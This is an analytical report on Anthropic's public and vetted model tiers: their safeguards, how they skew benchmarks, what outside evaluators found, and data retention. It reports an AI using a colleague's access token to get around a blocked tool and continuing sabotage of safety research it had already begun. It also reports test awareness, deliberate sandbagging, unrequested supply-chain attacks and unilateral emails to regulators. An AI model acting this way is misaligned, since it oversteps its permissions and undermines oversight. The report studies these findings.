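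The order that led to the June suspension depended on each user's nationality, which Anthropic could not verify. Its current admission rules would not solve this, because Anthropic accepts a driver's license as proof of identity, and a license does not generally prove citizenship. To comply without cutting off everyone, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship from every user of both models and a way to confirm that the person using the model was the one who had supplied it.

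OpenAI has a separate program for government users. Its terms limit access to authorized defensive work for an approved government mission or government-validated infrastructure. Contractors may use the models only to support that work, and the terms prohibit offensive operations. OpenAI accepts some government and defense customers but restricts what they do, whereas Anthropic may refuse a firm because of who its main customers are.

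### Giving customers results instead of the model

A developer can also restrict what the product does, and then the developer needs to know less about each customer. Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, works this way and now runs on Mythos 5.2. The customer's staff do not instruct Mythos directly, so they can't simply tell it to break into a competitor's network.

This reduces the damage that a stolen login or a dishonest employee can do, but some risk remains because attackers can also use a description of a flaw. Someone could submit stolen code, or open-source code that many companies run, and use another model to turn the findings into exploits. A customer might also hide instructions to the model in the code, as in prompt injection. Since September, though, anyone has been able to search source code with Fable, so Claude Security adds less to this danger than it would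 have in June.

The product's limits also exclude useful work. A list of flaws in source code cannot show whether an attacker could get through a company's firewall, or whether staff would notice the break-in. Claude Security is part of the Enterprise plan, so a small company on a cheaper plan doesn't get it.

Other companies can offer similar services with vetted models. Anthropic accepts applications for two kinds. One is a managed service, in which a security firm's staff operate the model and give the customer a finished report. The other is a constrained product, which customers use themselves without directing the model or seeing its raw output. Anthropic approves constrained products only for defensive work, and it does not yet allow products that let customers write their own instructions to a vetted model. OpenAI's partner program offers the same two forms, in which either trained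 partner staff operate the model or customers use restricted products inside tools they already have.

A managed service suits the engineer who maintains the file server if she needs a break-in test but cannot get Red Team Access herself. She hires an approved firm, whose staff run the test with her permission and send her the report. She has to pay the firm and trust it with her code. The developer has fewer people to vet, but each approved firm works on many customers' systems, so a thief who takes over one of its accounts may learn about flaws in all of them.

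## What each tier shows and what it hides

Fable and Mythos share the same weights. Anthropic can look at both, but someone who studies only one can easily reach the wrong conclusion about the other. Tests of Mythos measure what the model can do, while tests of Fable measure what the public can get out of it, which also depends on the filters and on the older models that take over when a filter triggers.

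### Notices, and a safeguard without one

People who use Fable in Anthropic's apps see a notice naming the new model whenever a filter redirects their request. For companies that build their own software on Fable, Anthropic says the programming interface blocks the request by default and returns a code for the reason. A company can instead choose to have an older model answer automatically, and the response then records the change. The company's customers may never find out about the change, since the company decides what its software shows them.

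The notices help people find the filters' mistakes. The software engineer Addy Osmani listed several requests the filters had wrongly flagged, including code with a variable named "DNA" and a question about the model's favorite lobe-finned fish. The filters apparently took both for biology. If Opus had answered without a notice, users would have had nothing to report.

At Fable 5's launch, users received no notice when the safeguard on AI research, described earlier, took effect. According to the original system card passage, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic could, for example, change the user's prompt, steer the model by adjusting its internal calculations, or fine-tune a small part of it. Fable would still answer, but its answers would be worse.

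Anthropic expected the affected requests, about 0.03 percent of traffic, to come from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. The effect on them could have been large. If they made up 0.1 percent of organizations and each sent an average amount of traffic, about 30 percent of their requests would have received weaker help. If each sent ten times the average, the share would have been about 3 percent.

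Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a contract does little to stop companies willing to break it, which explains why Anthropic added a safeguard. Anthropic explained why it hid the safeguard in a statement that Willison reproduces. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

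Hiding a filter makes some sense, because someone who sees a notice can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. But the same is true of the cyber and biology filters, which Anthropic had made visible. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert asked why AI research did not simply get a classifier like the other fields.

According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic fixed the problem within 48 hours of the protest. Requests that trigger this safeguard now go to an Opus model with a notice, as in the other fields. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that the change might mean more false positives for users while the company refined the new classifiers.

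### Why hidden weakening harms research more than a refusal

When a model refuses a request, the researcher knows what is missing, but a secretly weakened answer can give her a false result. Suppose a research group uses a model to build and test 100 ideas for training language models faster, and half of the ideas are good. If the model openly refuses to work on 10 of them, the group has 90 sound results and can test the other 10 some other way. If the model secretly does poor work on those 10, they all seem to fail. Assuming half of those 10 are good too, the group sees 55 failures and has to repeat all 55 tests to find the 5 good ideas among them.

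Deliberately weakening a model in one field pushes every result in that field in the same direction, so more trials with the same model only make the false result look firmer. Careful researchers already check their work for ordinary model mistakes, but those are scattered, so more trials usually help to average them out.

People the safeguard never affected also doubt the model, because they can't confirm that it didn't affect them. Lambert wrote that he could not trust the model for his own work building models. After the reversal, he praised Anthropic for moving quickly but said that the change did not fully repair the trust. Anthropic had less goodwill by then. Goldman notes that it had already faced complaints this year over unannounced changes to Claude Code, which developers said made the tool worse.

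Anthropic disclosed the limits on AI research that it trained into version 5.2, so researchers know which kinds of work to be careful with. But these limits are part of the model, and presumably no filter triggers when a user reaches one. A researcher who gets a poor answer about training a language model still can't tell whether the cause is a deliberate limit or an ordinary weakness.

### Hiding the model's reasoning from copiers

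Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Lambert thinks this text is especially useful for distillation, because a model trained on it picks up the original's way of working as well as its answers. He suspects that developers can't fully stop people from extracting it without making their models less intelligent. He presents this as a guess, since the companies publish little about how the copying works.

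A developer that fears copying therefore has a reason to hide or shorten the reasoning that customers see, but doing so takes away one way for users and researchers to notice bad behavior. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 had to submit a code change, but the environment blocked the usual tool for security reasons. The model found another employee's access token and used it to submit the change. In its reasoning, it called this "ethically questionable" just before going ahead. Someone who saw only the finished change would not know that the model had raised the problem and then ignored it.

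Anthropic argues that if its model took steps toward serious harm at another company, the people running the model there would probably notice, partly by reading its reasoning text, but it counts this as only a weak protection. The text is also becoming less informative, because Mythos 5 wrote denser reasoning than earlier models, with more jargon and occasional stray words in other languages.

Osmani's one firm request to Anthropic was for transparency about the safeguards on copying and AI development. If Anthropic notified users when such a safeguard was triggered, they would know to treat the answer with caution, even if the details stayed secret.

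### What a test score measures

The same model can get three different scores on the same test. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the public filters trigger on 20 of them. Suppose also that Mythos solves 90 percent of any group of tasks and the fallback model solves 80 percent.

| What the researcher tests | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos | 90 |
| Fable, with an older model answering blocked requests | 88 |
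| Fable through the programming interface, with its default settings | 72 |

The last score is so low because a blocked request gets no answer and counts as a failure. A researcher who didn't know about the default could conclude that Fable is much worse than Mythos at ordinary work.

In this simple case, if *k* is the share of tasks that trigger the filters, *M* the score of the unfiltered model and *O* the score of the fallback model:

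Public score with fallback = (1 − *k*) × *M* + *k* × *O*

Real tests don't follow the formula closely. With the earlier figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1, the formula predicts a score of 86.9 percent for Fable 5, but its actual score was 84.3 percent. Outsiders therefore can't reliably infer the underlying model's ability from a public score.

Published tables add confusion when they mix the tiers. Anthropic decided test by test whether to evaluate Mythos 5 without safeguards or Fable 5 with them, and labeled which one it had used. It mislabeled the charts for three sets of tests, and corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" two days after the launch. Lambert warned readers that the public would not necessarily get the headline scores. Differences in safeguards also complicate comparisons with other companies. Anthropic ran its exploit-writing comparison with all safeguards off and cautioned that the results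 might not match public leaderboards, where models usually run with their normal restrictions.

Safeguards can make a model look less capable on biology tests than it is. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes an index that combines a model's scores on several tests relevant to biological weapons. Some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers have added safeguards that refuse risky questions. For example, an older model that answers every question and gets 60 percent right scores 60. A newer, more capable model that refuses 40 percent of the questions and gets 80 percent of the rest right scores 48. SecureBio finds that frontier models are still improving overall, even when it counts refusals against them.

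What the model knows behind its refusals matters because the filters protect only the hosted model. Anthropic thinks a determined, highly sophisticated government attacker could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unfiltered biology abilities, for example by stealing the weights. People need to know how the unfiltered model performs to judge that danger, since a test of Fable would understate it. A high Mythos score, however, is little guide to what a member of the public could get from Fable, because that depends on how well the filters resist attack.

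### Which findings carry over

Findings about how the model tends to behave mostly apply to both tiers. Anthropic reasoned in its launch post that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned (that is, as well behaved) as Mythos 5 because the two are the same underlying model. If that model tends to exaggerate its progress or use other people's access tokens, users of both tiers are at risk.

Anthropic ran its main alignment tests on Mythos 5 alone. It had other models conduct about 2,900 investigations that tried to provoke deception, recklessness, cooperation with misuse and other bad behavior. In rare cases, Mythos 5 reported suspected wrongdoing on its own initiative, for example by trying to email a company's board or a regulator about fraud. That finding matters as much to a company that gives Fable access to its email as it does to a Mythos customer.

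Findings about cooperation with misuse carry over less well, because the filters are meant to change that behavior. Anthropic checked this with a smaller set of about 440 investigations of Fable 5 with its safeguards on, all of them attempts to get help with something harmful. More than half of the conversations fell back to Opus, and Fable 5 seemed less open to misuse than Opus 4.8. The public therefore sees a mixture of two models' behavior, and the earlier results on hidden instructions showed that the older model can be the weaker of the two.

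The hidden safeguard would have made it harder to apply findings from one tier to the other. Steering or fine-tuning changes how a model works, so a Fable user whose request was flagged would have used a version that the main alignment tests did not cover. The original system card had a footnote about the alignment of such versions, but Anthropic removed the footnote when it changed the safeguard.

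### What outside evaluators received and found

AISI, the UK institute that got partway past Fable 5's filters, also tested the model without them. Anthropic gave AISI early versions of Mythos 5 for cyber tests, another pre-release version for behavioral tests, and the final filters. AISI could therefore study both what an attacker would gain by bypassing the filters and how hard they were to bypass.

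AISI ran its cyber tests on simulated networks. On one that resembled a company's, Mythos 5 completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. On a similar network with some basic defenses, it reached step 21 of 23, and no model had got further. It failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which Mythos Preview had managed in 3 of 10 attempts. No people were defending these networks during the tests, so the results probably overstate how well the model would do against an alert security team.

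AISI's behavior tests checked whether Mythos 5, acting as a research assistant at an AI company, would sabotage safety research. It never did so unprompted. When testers had it continue a record in which it had already begun the sabotage, it carried on more often than earlier models did. Anthropic does not consider this actively dangerous, because the testers supplied the first steps. AISI could read the model's full reasoning and used special access to make the tests more realistic. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, but Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 1.3 percent of the tests that began with such a record and in none of the others.

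METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks, had more limited access. It tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 through the API on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and Anthropic gave it a little additional information. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but it sometimes misread detailed instructions. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks were too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities, and METR said it would need more time, tests and information to judge more confidently.

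According to thezvi, METR tested an early version of 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR was uncertain but thought that even this version probably couldn't fully automate AI research at Anthropic. That judgment is somewhat more likely to hold for the weaker released model, but METR based it partly on results that Anthropic had measured itself.

thezvi also describes a separate METR estimate, published a few days earlier, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. It concerned a newer internal model that is in neither tier. Even vetted customers, then, don't see the most advanced model that Anthropic uses. In the 5.2 system card, the company held that the model did not double the pace of its research. thezvi thinks the evidence was too close to that line to support such confidence. A day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged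 in its stock-offering documents that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models.

When a developer switches off the filters, outsiders can measure how often a model carries out unrequested attacks. In September, AISI ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation without the company's cyber classifiers. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people install, in 29.2 percent of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

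This risk applies directly to vetted customers who run Astra with looser filters. The risk to the public is less clear, because the classifiers might have stopped some of these attacks. AISI would have to repeat the test with the classifiers on to find out. OpenAI's figure of 0.07 percent for GPT-6 Cyber doesn't answer this, because it comes from a different test of a retrained model.

### The missing outside review in biology

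Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel chemical or biological weapon, but it disclosed no independent review of that judgment. It did let outsiders test a near-final version of the model for other risks, such as automated AI research. Critics who examined the published evidence agreed that Anthropic's judgment was probably right, but they found it highly concerning that nobody outside the company had checked it.

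The critics had two main reasons. The judgment depended heavily on the opinions of a few people, and only three experts gave feedback on how much the model would help with chemical weapons. One automated test may also have underestimated the model. In that test, people had two to three hours to solve a problem about RNA, while the model had two hours and a budget of a million tokens, worth about $50. They estimated that the people had two to ten times as many resources as the model.

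Outsiders take part in Anthropic's biology tests. For Mythos 5, the consulting firm Deloitte provided a panel of testers, and Dyno Therapeutics helped design two of the tests. But taking part in a test is different from checking the conclusion, which would require the unpublished results and the chance to ask Anthropic questions about them.

Such a review matters more when the judgment is less clear-cut. In June, Anthropic gave six teams of biologists access to Mythos 5 and asked them to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams without specialists in plant disease did better than all three teams with them. Anthropic considered this the strongest sign from any single test that the model could stand in for specialists. Six teams are too few to prove that it can, but the result means reasonable experts could disagree about the company's conclusion.

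### What deeper access would add

SecureBio says that evaluators' access varies between developers and that companies often decide for themselves what outsiders may test. It wants the US government to require independent biology tests for any model the government buys or deploys. SecureBio works on such tests, so it could benefit from this rule, but its description of uneven access matches what AISI and METR received.

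A helpful-only version would help evaluators tell whether a model can't do a task or won't. They can't fully tell from Mythos, because it keeps most of its trained refusals. Anthropic used a helpful-only version for its own trials with biology and chemistry experts. Even that version sometimes considered refusing a dangerous task or deliberately doing it badly, though Anthropic thinks this did not affect its conclusions. An outside evaluator with the same version could check that claim.

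Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes recognizes that it is in a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Anthropic's researchers can look for signs of this in the model's internal calculations and suppress them to see whether the behavior gets worse. Outsiders who see only the model's text, and not those calculations, have to trust the company's account of the result.

A helpful-only model would be a valuable target for thieves, and wider access to a model's internals could make the model easier to copy. A developer could reduce these risks by having evaluators work on its computers, but it could then watch what they do. The safe harbor described earlier would not help, because it lifts no filters.

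### What the developer learns from wide release

A large group of public users finds rare problems that a small vetted group would probably miss. Suppose a new kind of misuse appears in one session out of 100,000. A vetted group that runs 10,000 sessions has about a 10 percent chance of producing at least one case. Public users who run 10 million sessions will produce about 100 cases, enough for the developer to see a pattern. Many of the model's own mistakes also appear in the vetted tier, so Mythos customers benefit when Fable users report them.

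In the public tier, the developer sees failed attempts at misuse more easily than successful ones, because a prompt that gets past the filters isn't flagged. In the vetted tier, a dishonest request can look like authorized work, but the developer can learn how much the model helps skilled people when the filters are lifted.

### Data retention and its cost

Anthropic keeps records for 30 days to catch attacks spread across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Each could pass for an innocent question, but together they are easy to recognize as an attack. The same can be true of a spying or extortion campaign.

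The 30-day rule changed nothing for ordinary consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. It affected organizations with zero-data-retention agreements, whose prompts and answers Anthropic had not stored. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the records, but a small group of approved reviewers can in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

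Even this can be too much for a law firm or a bank. Some must control who sees confidential legal material or financial information, and a company that lets a new supplier store its data may have to notify its customers and change its contracts. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* says the rule also brings safety monitoring close to "potential government visibility." Government agencies may take an interest in records that are stored rather than deleted.

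Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system that lets customers keep the records themselves. It designed the system with more than 100 customers, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can hold the encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems look for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen logins or attempts to develop cyberattacks. If a customer chooses fully automated review, the customer's own staff investigate the warnings, and nobody at Anthropic reads the records.

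According to Axios, Anthropic claims that this protects customers as well as zero retention would, while still letting the company police malicious use. It should work well when someone steals an employee's login, because the employer wants to catch the thief. It is weaker when the employer, or the person who reviews the warnings, is misusing the model. It may also miss an attack spread across several companies' accounts, unless Anthropic's systems can compare warnings from different customers.

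OpenAI had announced a similar system two weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI says it would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal, without the prompts or answers behind it. It was still testing the system with early customers, so neither company had yet shown that this method could catch misuse as reliably as keeping its own records.

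Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company is introducing its system in phases from fall 2026. In September, Anthropic promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system reaches them. Until then, it has agreed to do without records it described as necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse. It seems to trust these customers more than the public, or to think the risk of a few months' delay is smaller than the risk of losing their business.

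The table shows what each group can learn from the two tiers.

| Who is looking | What the public tier shows | What the vetted tier shows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | How the model and its fallback perform on their work, with a notice in the apps when a filter triggers | How the model performs with fewer filters in their own field | Limits trained into the weights, and stronger models that the developer keeps for itself |
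| Independent researchers | What a member of the public can get | Little beyond what the developer publishes, unless they pass vetting | How much of a low score comes from refusals, and how often vetted users misuse the model |
| Outside evaluators | How well the filters resist expert attack | What the model can do and how it behaves on its own | Whatever the developer leaves out of their access, which may include internals, a helpful-only version or the final model |
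| The developer | Rare errors, common false positives and attempts at misuse | What skilled people achieve when little gets in their way | Misuse that fools the filters or looks like authorized work, and records that customers keep to themselves |
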